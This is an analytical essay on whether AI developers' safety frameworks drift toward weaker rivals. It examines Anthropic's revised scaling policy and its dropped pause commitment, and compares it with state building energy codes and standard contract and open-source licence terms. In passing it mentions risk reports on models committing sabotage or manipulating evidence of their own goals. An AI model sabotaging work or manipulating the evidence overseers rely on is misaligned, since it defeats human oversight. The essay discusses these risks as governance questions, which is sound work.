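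A promise to match safer rivals raises safety standards instead of lowering them. Suppose three developers sell models with risks of 10, 8 and 6, and each has promised to match the safest. All three would end up at 6. If the safest developer then cut its risk by 10%, the other two would have to follow it to 5.4, and five such cuts in all would bring everyone to about 3.5.

The downward rule is stronger than the upward one, though. A developer that is allowed to take more risk saves time and money by doing so, so downward drift needs no other incentive. Upward matching stops once all three developers reach 6 and resumes only when one of them pays for a new improvement.

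Evidence that would justify relaxing safeguards is also easier to get than evidence that would require strengthening them. Anyone with access to a competitor's model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests, and a developer can cite failures as a reason to relax its own safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards depends on "strong evidence", and for safeguards such as the protection of model weights, the rival holds most of that evidence.

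### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it removed that language, along with the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for all leading developers. The July version has the same structure.

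| Type of danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known types of biological or chemical weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing rare experts in the design of new weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
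| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely |
| Automated AI research | Security research, central records, alignment tests and reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious staff and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

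The "much stronger security" is roughly SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to keep model weights safe from hostile states. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to present this as its own commitment. The old escape clause always allowed Anthropic to drop to a lower standard if rivals were careless, but the high standard was the default. Now the lower standard is the default, and Anthropic moves up from it if rivals do or if it is clearly ahead of them.

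Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but wrote that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. The company had meanwhile promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its stronger models, and published one for Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

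Version 3 also covers fewer threats. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons and its references to cyberattacks without giving a reason. They suggest that the company may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category in the policy, only a subject under assessment, but leaving them out became harder to defend in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

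### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses its ability to do research on the strongest models and to influence the industry. A pause meant to reduce risk could therefore increase it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that he doubted unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

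The argument for continuing depends on whether a careful developer would raise the risk of catastrophe by pausing alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 4% if a careful developer and a careless one both continue, 1% if both pause, and 5% if the careful one pauses alone and the careless one takes the lead. The careful developer should then continue, even though a joint pause would be much better. If pausing alone would instead lower the risk to 3%, the argument fails.

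Nobody can measure whether the true figure is nearer to 3% or 5%. Anthropic emphasises the research and influence it would lose by pausing. By contrast, Williams and Freund say a pause would credibly signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and might push governments or rivals to act. A report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would cause less alarm.

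The argument is also easy to overuse, because some competitor will nearly always be willing to continue. A company could use it to justify almost any risk unless it said in advance how much worse pausing alone would have to be before it would continue. Anthropic also acted on a forecast, since it wrote in both February and July that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic gave two further reasons. Uncertain test results had made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered, and governments were more interested in growth and competitiveness than in regulating severe risks. Anthropic had not yet defined its higher safeguards, so it could have kept its promises on paper by making them easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose. It also cited RAND's judgement that the highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help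 from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They describe three choices. Anthropic could have paused when its old policy required it to and fallen behind. It could have kept its promise to pause and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency in return. They prefer the third choice, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

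They still expect the change to make the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely. They also think Anthropic let people believe its pause commitment was firmer than it was. In their view, it could have replaced that commitment with ones it could keep on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. They worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Those companies could weaken their promises without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

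Events since then have weakened one part of this defence. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic announced a longer delay in November. A leading developer can evidently tolerate a pause of a few weeks, but this doesn't show that it could tolerate a year-long pause, which building SL4 security might require.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company will do in three situations. It uses the term "highly capable" in two of them to mean that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

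| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Must it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
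| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard, at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table includes no promise to delay for the situation where the pressure would be greatest, when Anthropic is not clearly ahead and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures. In a close race with four companies, one such competitor could release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay, even if the other three were careful. Anthropic would then be bound only to "strongly consider" pausing. It added this wording in April 2026, after readers had asked for clarification, and said the wording clarified a freedom it already had.

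Anthropic has set some procedural rules for using marginal risk. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. When industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. The report must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where Anthropic's own contribution is small. In the earlier example, these rules would make the climb from 10 to 16.1 public but would not stop it.

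The four amendments between February and July changed the policy in different directions. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February text covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the new text, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new threshold therefore requires less harm but more ability, so some models would cross only the old threshold and others only the new one.

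In July the company reduced the number of employees entitled to read its unredacted Risk Reports. It used to share them with all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 people. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information as reasons, and did not mention rivals' actions.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its own policy's threshold for automated AI research. Under the July text, companies meet that threshold if their models can replace all their research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also meet it if they "observe or expect" AI progress at double the usual rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

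Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. Effective scale then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in a normal year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate.

In July Anthropic also excluded a doubtful case, in which progress would have slowed to half its normal speed without AI tools but stays at normal speed with them. The company does not count this because the overall pace has not risen, even though AI has doubled progress compared with a world without those tools.

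The judgement was close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

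On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. These statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on expectations. Anthropic had reason to do so, since it had admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened.

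The determination activated Anthropic's plan for this threshold, but much of the plan was already under way, and it is hard to name a safeguard that began because the company met the threshold. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met its goal for internal attack testing on 6 October by building an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons. METR had also reviewed the relevant part of the August Risk Report before the announcement. Zinner found that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, with further reports to follow.

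The stronger measures remained recommendations, including security at about the level of SL4 and controls that would bind every employee, even the chief executive. Anthropic would also need a strong argument that its models had not acquired dangerous goals in training, and the argument would have to account for the possibility that the models had manipulated the evidence. The policy's planned measures address parts of this, but Anthropic did not have to show that they were sufficient before continuing. The rewrite made a practical difference here, because under the older approach Anthropic would have had to meet the higher security standard, pause, or publicly invoke its escape clause.

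The wording also leaves it unclear whether outside review is required. Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. But it based its November determination on future models, so it could argue that no existing model triggers this rule. In its plan for the threshold, Anthropic also promises a review by at least one outside expert, which should ensure some outside review if the company treats the plan as binding.

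Competition also limits what such a review can tell the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since sharing research methods could make the race faster, but readers still cannot check how close the threshold was.

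### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Three weeks after the determination, Anthropic went beyond what its policy required. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this waiting period could grow over time.

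Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, with a government agency able to extend it. Anthropic is willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of that initial period, which gives an unusually concrete measure of the collective-action problem.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. Even that figure assumes no other progress during the waits, but Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. This position rejects the collective-action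 argument, because it would require Anthropic to stop even if a rival then took its place.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He presents the delay and the waiting period as first steps that the company hopes to formalize later. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as the newest, so neither measure was yet part of its framework.

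### Imitation or common pressure

As with first versions, the dates and wording of revisions can help show whether a company copied a rival or responded to the same pressure. The reasons companies give can also help, although a company may prefer blaming competition in general to admitting that it followed a particular rival.

OpenAI's 2025 clause fits the copying explanation fairly well. It appeared six months after Anthropic had broadened its own, and both clauses apply when another developer reaches a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. But DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, between the two dates, which gave every American developer a new reason to think about less cautious rivals. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, a promise that does not appear in Williams and Freund's account of Anthropic's clause. OpenAI may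 have borrowed the idea and tightened it, or arrived at it independently.

Anthropic does not appear to have been imitating a rival when it weakened its own framework. It blamed competition but did not point to any rival's weaker policy as its model, and it admitted that the dangerous race it described was still in the future. Anthropic was responding to what rivals might do, so comparing policy texts would not have predicted the change.

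Williams and Freund's fear of a chain reaction has little support so far. Microsoft published its revision in the same month as Anthropic, probably too soon to be reacting to it, and Meta's revision mostly added commitments. OpenAI had published no new version by September. None of the three clearly dropped a pause commitment because Anthropic had. Companies often take a year or more to revise a framework, so a reaction could still come.

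It is just as hard to tell whether companies follow rivals upward. OpenAI paused training in August, Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. The day Anthropic announced the delay, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to the headline of *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). One company may have been following another, but all of them were also under public pressure after months of news about AI models breaking into other companies' systems.

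Amodei describes one way companies could imitate each other without it showing in any policy. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He has an obvious interest in this account and names no examples, but a researcher could test it by asking recruiters at other companies. Anthropic could receive similar messages itself if candidates began to turn it down over the loss of its pause commitment.

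The Future of Life Institute's grades also do not show whether companies weaken their frameworks in response to rivals, because they rate the frameworks as they stand. A company can weaken a strong policy and still rank first, or improve a poor one and stay near the bottom. The institute's 2026 index gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B−, although its reviewers criticised the company for withdrawing the pause commitment. OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

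The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it chooses the panel that awards the grades. Such a panel is likely to judge the loss of a pause commitment severely, so its verdict that companies are "moving the goalposts" needs support from studies like Zhu's, which compare the texts line by line. Anthropic's first place is more persuasive because the graders had little sympathy for the change.

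The revision that OpenAI promised in August should provide a better test, because the company will write it after seeing Anthropic's version 3. The case for a downward pull will be much stronger if the revision removes the requirement for safeguards during development and cites OpenAI's competitors. If it instead includes the August restrictions, Anthropic's retreat will not have set the standard for its closest rival.

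## What building-code adopters do when they may amend the model code

AI safety frameworks have a short record, but American states have copied and amended model building codes for decades, and the federal government estimates how strict each state's version is. The states' experience suggests that a template keeps raising standards only if its drafters update it regularly, adopters are allowed to exceed it, and someone inspects the result.

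### One edition of the energy code

The International Code Council, a private body, publishes model codes for most parts of a building. Its International Energy Conservation Code (IECC) sets minimum standards for features of new homes such as insulation, windows and the tightness of air ducts. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. Chen's *A Cooperative Federalism Model for Building Energy Codes* explains that the Council revises it every three years with input from industry, the public and governments, and that new editions tend to be stricter. Some states write a single code and forbid local changes. Others set a minimum that towns may exceed, and "home rule" states let local governments decide.

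Home buyers can't check the insulation behind a finished wall, just as customers can't easily check an AI developer's safeguards. But an efficient home lowers its owner's bills, so builders should have an easier time selling efficiency than AI developers have selling protection against catastrophe.

Federal law requires the Department of Energy to judge whether each new edition of the model code would save energy. In the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that homes built to the 2024 edition would use 7.8% less energy on site and have 6.6% lower energy costs than homes built to the 2021 edition. This finding gave states two years, until 30 December 2026, to review their own codes. A state has to report its review, but according to the department's *State Certifications*, it only has to decide whether updating its residential code is appropriate, so it can meet the deadline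 by deciding to change nothing.

In *Energy Department Analysis Finds Proposed International Building Codes Would Cost Americans* (June 2026), the Department of Energy announced that it opposes nationwide adoption of the edition it had earlier endorsed. It estimates that adoption by every state would add $57 billion to construction costs over 20 years, compared with the codes states already have.

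The department's figures for Alabama help explain how it could reach both conclusions. The 2024 edition would add $4,426 to the cost of a new home there and save $457 a year in energy, so the owner would recover the extra cost in 9.7 years. Over 30 years, the savings would exceed the costs by $4,314. The department objects that many owners sell before they recover the money. A code can therefore save money over the life of a house and still cost the first buyer, whom the builder has to persuade, more than it saves them.

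New York and Rhode Island have adopted the 2024 edition. The Institute for Market Transformation (IMT), which promotes efficient buildings, reports that several other north-eastern states are working towards adopting it. IMT also reports that legislators in many states are resisting newer codes.

### The edition on paper and the edition in effect

Two organisations with opposing interests track what states adopt. One is the National Association of Home Builders, which publishes NAHB's *Energy Code Adoption by State*, and the other is the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which publishes ACEEE's *Buildings Summary*. Taking the newest entry for each state from these two catalogues, the Department of Energy and IMT gives this approximate count:

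| Statewide energy code for new homes | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 2024 edition | At least 2 |
| 2021 edition | About 14 |
| 2018 or 2015 edition | About 14 |
| 2012 or 2009 edition | About 6 |
| A code the state wrote itself | About 5 |
| No mandatory statewide code | About 9 |

Some entries date from 2024 or earlier, so a few states have probably moved to newer editions. The count also groups states that adopted the whole 2021 edition with states that removed its most demanding parts.

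The Department of Energy therefore estimates an "equivalent edition" for each state. Its analysts model how much energy new homes would use under the state's code, with all its amendments, and compare the result with the national editions. The trade magazine Building Enclosure describes the output as an index of the energy a home uses on site. Until about 2016, the department relied on a simpler review of each code's title and provisions, according to its *Status of State Energy Code Adoption*.

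The table gives the department's ratings for five states, including those on its pages for *New York* and *South Carolina*.

| State | Edition adopted | Effect of amendments on efficiency | Equivalent edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2024 | Not given | 2024 |
| California | State's own code | Not applicable | 2024 |
| Utah | 2021 | −28.1% | 2009 |
| Alabama | 2015 | −2.6% | 2009 |
| South Carolina | 2009 | None | 2009 |

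Utah and South Carolina adopted editions twelve years apart, but the Department of Energy gives their codes the same rating. Comparing only the codes' names would make Utah look far ahead. METR's count of elements in AI frameworks has the same weakness. The department estimates how much the whole text of a building code would change the outcome, but nobody can yet do this for an AI framework.

Amendments can also strengthen a code. The Department of Energy found that they improved efficiency by 1.7% in one state that uses the 2021 edition. The Southeast Energy Efficiency Alliance's *Beyond Adoption* explains that states amend codes to suit their climate, limit costs or fit existing policies, and that weakening amendments often help a code win political approval. If a state would otherwise not update its code, these amendments may raise the floor even though they make the new code weaker than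 the model.

The ratings show no sign that a shared model has drawn states to a single level. After states have copied the model code for decades, the codes in the table range from the 2009 edition to the 2024 edition. The actual spread may be wider, because the department gives California its newest rating, which doesn't measure how far a state's code exceeds the newest edition.

States differ partly because only some have rules that force updates. Colorado leaves building codes to local governments, but a town that chooses to update any of its other building codes must also adopt one of the three latest editions of the energy code. The share of Coloradans living under the 2015 edition or newer rose from nearly 87% in May 2022 to nearly 97% in November 2024. Maryland must adopt each new edition within 18 months and may not weaken it.

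Other states have paused code updates. North Carolina has barred them until 2031. California, long one of the leaders, passed a law in 2025 that blocks most changes to its residential codes until June 2031 and prevents cities from amending theirs in the meantime. AI frameworks have no fixed schedule for updates, and several developers have never revised theirs.

### Alabama's amendments and its limit on local codes

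Alabama's version of the 2015 edition, which took effect in October 2016, amended the insulation requirement for certain attics. Where the model code requires a rating of R-30, the *Alabama Residential Energy Code* accepts spray foam rated R-20 as "equivalent". By the amendment's figures for heat flow, 0.05 for the foam and 0.035 for the model's standard, the foam lets through about 43% more heat.

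Builders can instead have the whole house rated on an index where lower scores are better. Alabama accepts a score of 70, according to the International Energy Agency's *(2015 IECC) Residential Energy Code (Alabama)*. Massachusetts has required 55.

The Department of Energy estimates that Alabama's amendments made the code only 2.6% less efficient than the 2015 edition, so its "2009" rating looks harsh. ACEEE's *Residential Codes* describes the code as better than the 2009 edition but not equivalent to the 2015 one. A code that falls slightly short of one edition may be labeled as equivalent to a much weaker one if there is no closer match. But in a state that adopted the 2018 edition, the Department found that amendments had made the code 6.5% less efficient, yet still rated it as equivalent to 2018. The percentage is therefore a better guide than the label to what the amendments did.

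An adopter that amends a model code can also lose the tools that come with it. ADECA, the state agency that then ran Alabama's code, explains in *Alabama Energy and Residential Codes Board* that the state's changes were incompatible with the department's software for checking whether a house complies, so the state offered a grant for its own calculator.

Towns could still go further than the state, and by 2022 several had adopted the 2015 edition without Alabama's amendments. But home builders pressed for change, telling lawmakers that hidden features add no immediate value for the buyer and make new homes less affordable, according to NAHB's *Alabama Builders Achieve Codes Victory* (2023).

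Alabama's legislature passed a new law in 2024, with a Senate vote of 32 to 0 (LegiScan, *AL HB198*, 2024). The law, which appears in the Alabama Home Builders Licensure Board's *Alabama Code Chapter 14A* (2025), does two quite different things.

The law raises the minimum standard for building safety in general. From January 2027, home builders throughout the state must follow a residential building code, and any new local code must meet the state's minimum, though towns may exceed it. The state energy code is also a minimum, but towns may exceed it only if local conditions or a federal requirement call for stricter rules. The law also prevents towns from introducing a requirement for fire sprinklers in new homes, but towns that had one by March 2010 may keep it.

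The law gave the Home Builders Licensure Board the power to write the code. All nine board members come from lists drawn up by the Home Builders Association of Alabama, and seven must be builders. An advisory council proposes the text, but the board may reject it. The council has a wider membership, including the fire marshal, an architect, an insurer and a consumer representative.

Any Alabama town that has to weaken its energy code will do so because of this law, since the national model code never required towns to stop at the minimum. The case therefore supports a narrower worry than the pessimists' usual one: a template gives lawmakers a convenient level at which to cap everyone. A federal law overriding state AI laws might impose such a cap.

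Other states besides Alabama limit local codes that are stricter than the state's. Idaho bars them, and Minnesota allows them only in narrow circumstances. Montana lets towns offer incentives to builders who volunteer to meet a higher standard, but ACEEE found that no town had offered any.

### Stretch codes

A "stretch code" is a stricter code that a state writes and towns may adopt. It saves each town the work of drafting its own rules, and builders face two sets of rules instead of dozens. Illinois forbids towns from setting their own residential energy standards, whether weaker or stricter, but lets them adopt the state's stretch code.

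Massachusetts has had the widest uptake of a stretch code. ACEEE counted 289 of the state's 351 towns and cities using the code in May 2022, and 301 in a separate summary. New homes in those places had to reach an energy rating of 55 or lower, or earn outside certification from Energy Star or Passive House. New York's stretch code had reached only 14 local governments by November 2024, but one of them was New York City, so the number of places understates the code's effect.

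Stretch provisions have sometimes become part of a state's basic code. When Massachusetts adopted the 2018 edition, it tightened the rating in its basic code from 62 to 55, matching the stretch code. Maine made the 2021 edition an optional stretch code while the 2015 edition was still its basic one, then made the 2021 edition mandatory statewide in April 2025. Towns that moved early gave builders and inspectors some practice with the stricter rules. But state law also required Maine to keep its code close to the latest edition, and that may have been enough by itself to bring about the change.

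Stretch provisions are harder to trace into the mandatory part of the national model. Maine instead took its stretch code from the national text. The International Code Council has added optional appendices for places that want buildings to produce as much energy as they use. New Jersey adopted one for commercial buildings and let permit applicants decide whether to use it. The national model therefore makes ambitious provisions easier to copy without making them part of the minimum.

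Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are a little like a stretch code, but a developer that followed them would bind only itself, whereas a town that adopts a stretch code binds every builder who works there.

### Who writes the national model

Home builders have good reason to care about the national model code, since most states start from it. Government officials used to cast the final votes on the energy code. An unusually large number of city officials voted on the 2021 edition, and they approved a much stricter code over the builders' objections. In 2021 the International Code Council gave the decision to committees of officials, builders, manufacturers and other interested groups.

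Supporters of strict codes feared that the change would let industry slow the code's progress. The department estimates that the next edition still cut energy use by 7.8%, but nobody can say how strict that edition would have been under the old vote. A body that writes a template also has to consider whether anyone will adopt it. A milder edition that more states accept unamended could save more energy than a strict one that they weaken heavily, as Utah did.

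The argument over cost continues outside the committees. NAHB says there is a push to mandate "restrictive, costly energy codes" that raise house prices and save consumers little. NEEP, a group that promotes efficiency in the north-eastern states, replies in its *Building Energy Codes Roundup 2025* that the builders count the initial cost and ignore the savings over a building's life. It also cites an ACEEE analysis that found home construction in states that adopted the 2021 edition kept pace with national trends. That is some evidence against a collapse in building, but interest rates and labour shortages affect construction far more visibly than insulation rules do, so they could easily hide a modest effect.

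In *Building Code Reform Needs Longer Cycles and More Scrutiny*, Erickson (2026) argues for more time between editions of the model code so that cities can see how new provisions work in practice. A longer cycle would give drafters better evidence, but it would leave the states that always lag behind with an even older code. AI capabilities change much faster than houses do, so a long wait between editions would be a bigger problem for an AI template.

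### Whether builders stop at the legal minimum

The ratings measure codes, but field studies can show what builders do. In spring 2014, a research team visited 134 new homes at different stages of construction across Alabama, where the code at the time followed the 2009 edition. *Alabama Residential Energy Code Field Study* (Bartlett, Halverson and colleagues, 2017) used the team's observations to model the homes' energy use, which was on average 12% lower than in a home that only just met the code.

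Builders therefore exceeded the minimum on average, although some homes may have fallen below it. The study was also part of a programme to test whether training builders and inspectors would improve compliance. The Department of Energy (2022) published the results of a follow-up. By then, the state had its amended 2015 code.

The next table combines figures from the two studies, in thousands of British thermal units per square foot per year. The last two figures are calculated from the percentages in the follow-up.

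| | Energy use |
|---|---|
| Home that just meets the 2009 code | 22.4 |
| Average home in 2014 | 19.7 |
| Average home in the follow-up | 18.9 |
| Home that just meets Alabama's 2015 code | 18.3 |

The maximum energy use implied by the code fell by about 18%, but the average home improved by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant under the study's rules. Builders had already closed about two-thirds of the gap between the old code and the new one before the state changed the law. Crediting the new code with the full 18% would therefore greatly overstate its effect on homes.

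The average home also went from 12% better than the old minimum to 3.4% worse than the new one. The new code may still have helped, since builders might have made no further progress without it. The study had no comparison group to show what they would have done. But the result doesn't fit the idea that everyone settles exactly at the minimum, or that practice automatically follows the text.

The 2014 homes had the most room for improvement in places that are hard to inspect. Bartlett and colleagues estimated how much energy the state would save each year if new homes met the 2015 code on each feature. Leaks in air ducts and the outer shell of the house accounted for 56% of the possible savings. An inspector usually needs a pressure test to find these leaks. Lighting, which is easy to see, accounted for 24%, so difficulty of inspection explains only part of the shortfall.

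States differ in how seriously they check whether builders follow the code. Delaware requires a certified specialist to test homes for leaks, while Arkansas weakened the model code's requirement for duct tests. Maine's code is one of the newest in the country and applies everywhere in the state, but smaller municipalities, home to about 40% of the population, don't have to enforce it.

A lender can sometimes do part of an inspector's job by requiring builders to follow a code. Alaska has no mandatory statewide energy code for homes, but the Alaska Housing Finance Corporation requires one for the projects it finances. Those projects are about 20% of the market, yet about 68% of new homes meet the standard. Builders often don't know who will finance a sale, so many probably follow the corporation's rules in case it does.

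An AI inspector would have a harder job than the team in Alabama. Inspectors can compare the numbers from a pressure test, and a house stays the same after they leave. But an AI developer can change a model or its filters within days, and experts still disagree about how to test for some of the most serious dangers.

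## Whether better terms spread once a licence or contract is standard

The International Code Council updates its model energy code every three years, but most standard licences and contracts have no such schedule. Programmers still release software under licences from the 1980s and 1990s, and for years lawyers copied a bond clause whose purpose few of them could explain. But other standard terms have changed across a whole market within months.

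### Why a familiar clause can beat a better one

In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, Kahan and Klausner (1997) describe two benefits of using a contract term that others also use. Learning benefits come from past use, because courts have already interpreted the wording and lawyers know its faults. Network benefits come from other people's present and future use, which continues to produce court rulings and advisers who understand the term.

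A company that drafts a better clause gives up some of both benefits. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012) point out in *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution* that the company also takes a risk from which others may profit. If a court interprets the new clause badly, the first user bears the loss, but if the clause works, anyone can copy it.

Suppose ten companies use the same clause. It is worth 10 to each company, plus 1 for every other company that uses it, so each gets 10 + 9 = 19. A better clause is worth 14, plus the same 1 for every other user. If all ten companies switched to it, each would get 14 + 9 = 23, but a company that switched alone would get only 14.

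| Companies already using the new clause | Next company's value if it stays | Value if it switches | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 14 | −5 |
| 1 | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | −1 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | +1 |
| 9 | 10 | 23 | +13 |

The first three companies to switch are worse off until others follow. From the fourth onward, each company gains immediately. The better clause will therefore spread only if three companies switch first, trusting the rest to follow, or if seven switch together. Those seven would get 14 + 6 = 20 each even if nobody joined them.

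Companies may also keep an old clause because it suits them, or because their lawyers have little reason to change it. In *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (1996), Kahan and Klausner consider how lawyers' interests and psychological biases can produce standard terms. For example, a lawyer who drafts an unusual clause takes the blame alone if it goes wrong, but shares the blame with the whole profession for copying a bad standard one.

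### A few licences for most software

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same licence.

RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) estimates that permissive licences overtook copyleft ones some time between 2014 and 2017. The permissive share reached 82% in 2022 and fell to 73% in 2025, but the recent samples are small, and a separate dataset of software packages shows no such fall. These figures also exclude projects with no licence, which probably make up at least 80% of those on the code-hosting site GitHub.

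A few texts dominate the permissive group. According to *Top Open Source licenses in 2025*, the MIT licence received 1.53 million page views on the Open Source Initiative's website that year, compared with 344,000 for Apache 2.0. MIT accounted for about 58% of the views of the twenty most popular licences, although page views measure interest and not use. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found a similar pattern among 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, where permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, made up over 60% of the licences that developers reported.

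The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences that meet its definition of open source, has tried to reduce the number in use. In the *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* (2006), its committee classed nine of 58 licences as popular, nine as redundant and 24 as too specific to their authors for anyone else to reuse. The committee had begun by dividing licences into "recommended" and "non-recommended", but decided that this judgement belonged to the Initiative's board. It defended popularity as a reason to choose a licence, because a well-known text has "an established interpretive tradition" that reduces confusion and may guide judges. This is the learning benefit that Kahan and Klausner describe.

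The Initiative could not make anyone give up a licence. McCoy Smith, who had sat on the committee, wrote in 2012 that as far as he knew few licences had been retired because of the report, though new ones seemed to be appearing more slowly. Programmers probably did more than the campaign to concentrate use on a few licences.

New licences can still fix problems. The Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its approval of the OSC License, which removes doubts about how the MIT licence works under German law. The new licence carries less legal risk for developers in Germany, but approval cannot make it as familiar as the MIT licence.

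### The Linux kernel's refusal

In 2006 the Free Software Foundation was drafting version 3 of its software licence, the GPL, to replace the 1991 version. Ten maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rejected the second draft in *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Carvalho Chehab and colleagues, 2006).

The kernel maintainers had three main objections to the draft of GPL version 3. The draft restricted manufacturers' use of digital locks that prevent a device's owner from running modified software. The maintainers disliked some uses of such locks but refused to accept any limit on what people could do with the kernel. The draft also let authors add restrictions from a list, which could have split the GPL into versions that were hard to combine. Finally, the maintainers thought a company might endanger all its patents merely by putting a version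 3 program on its website.

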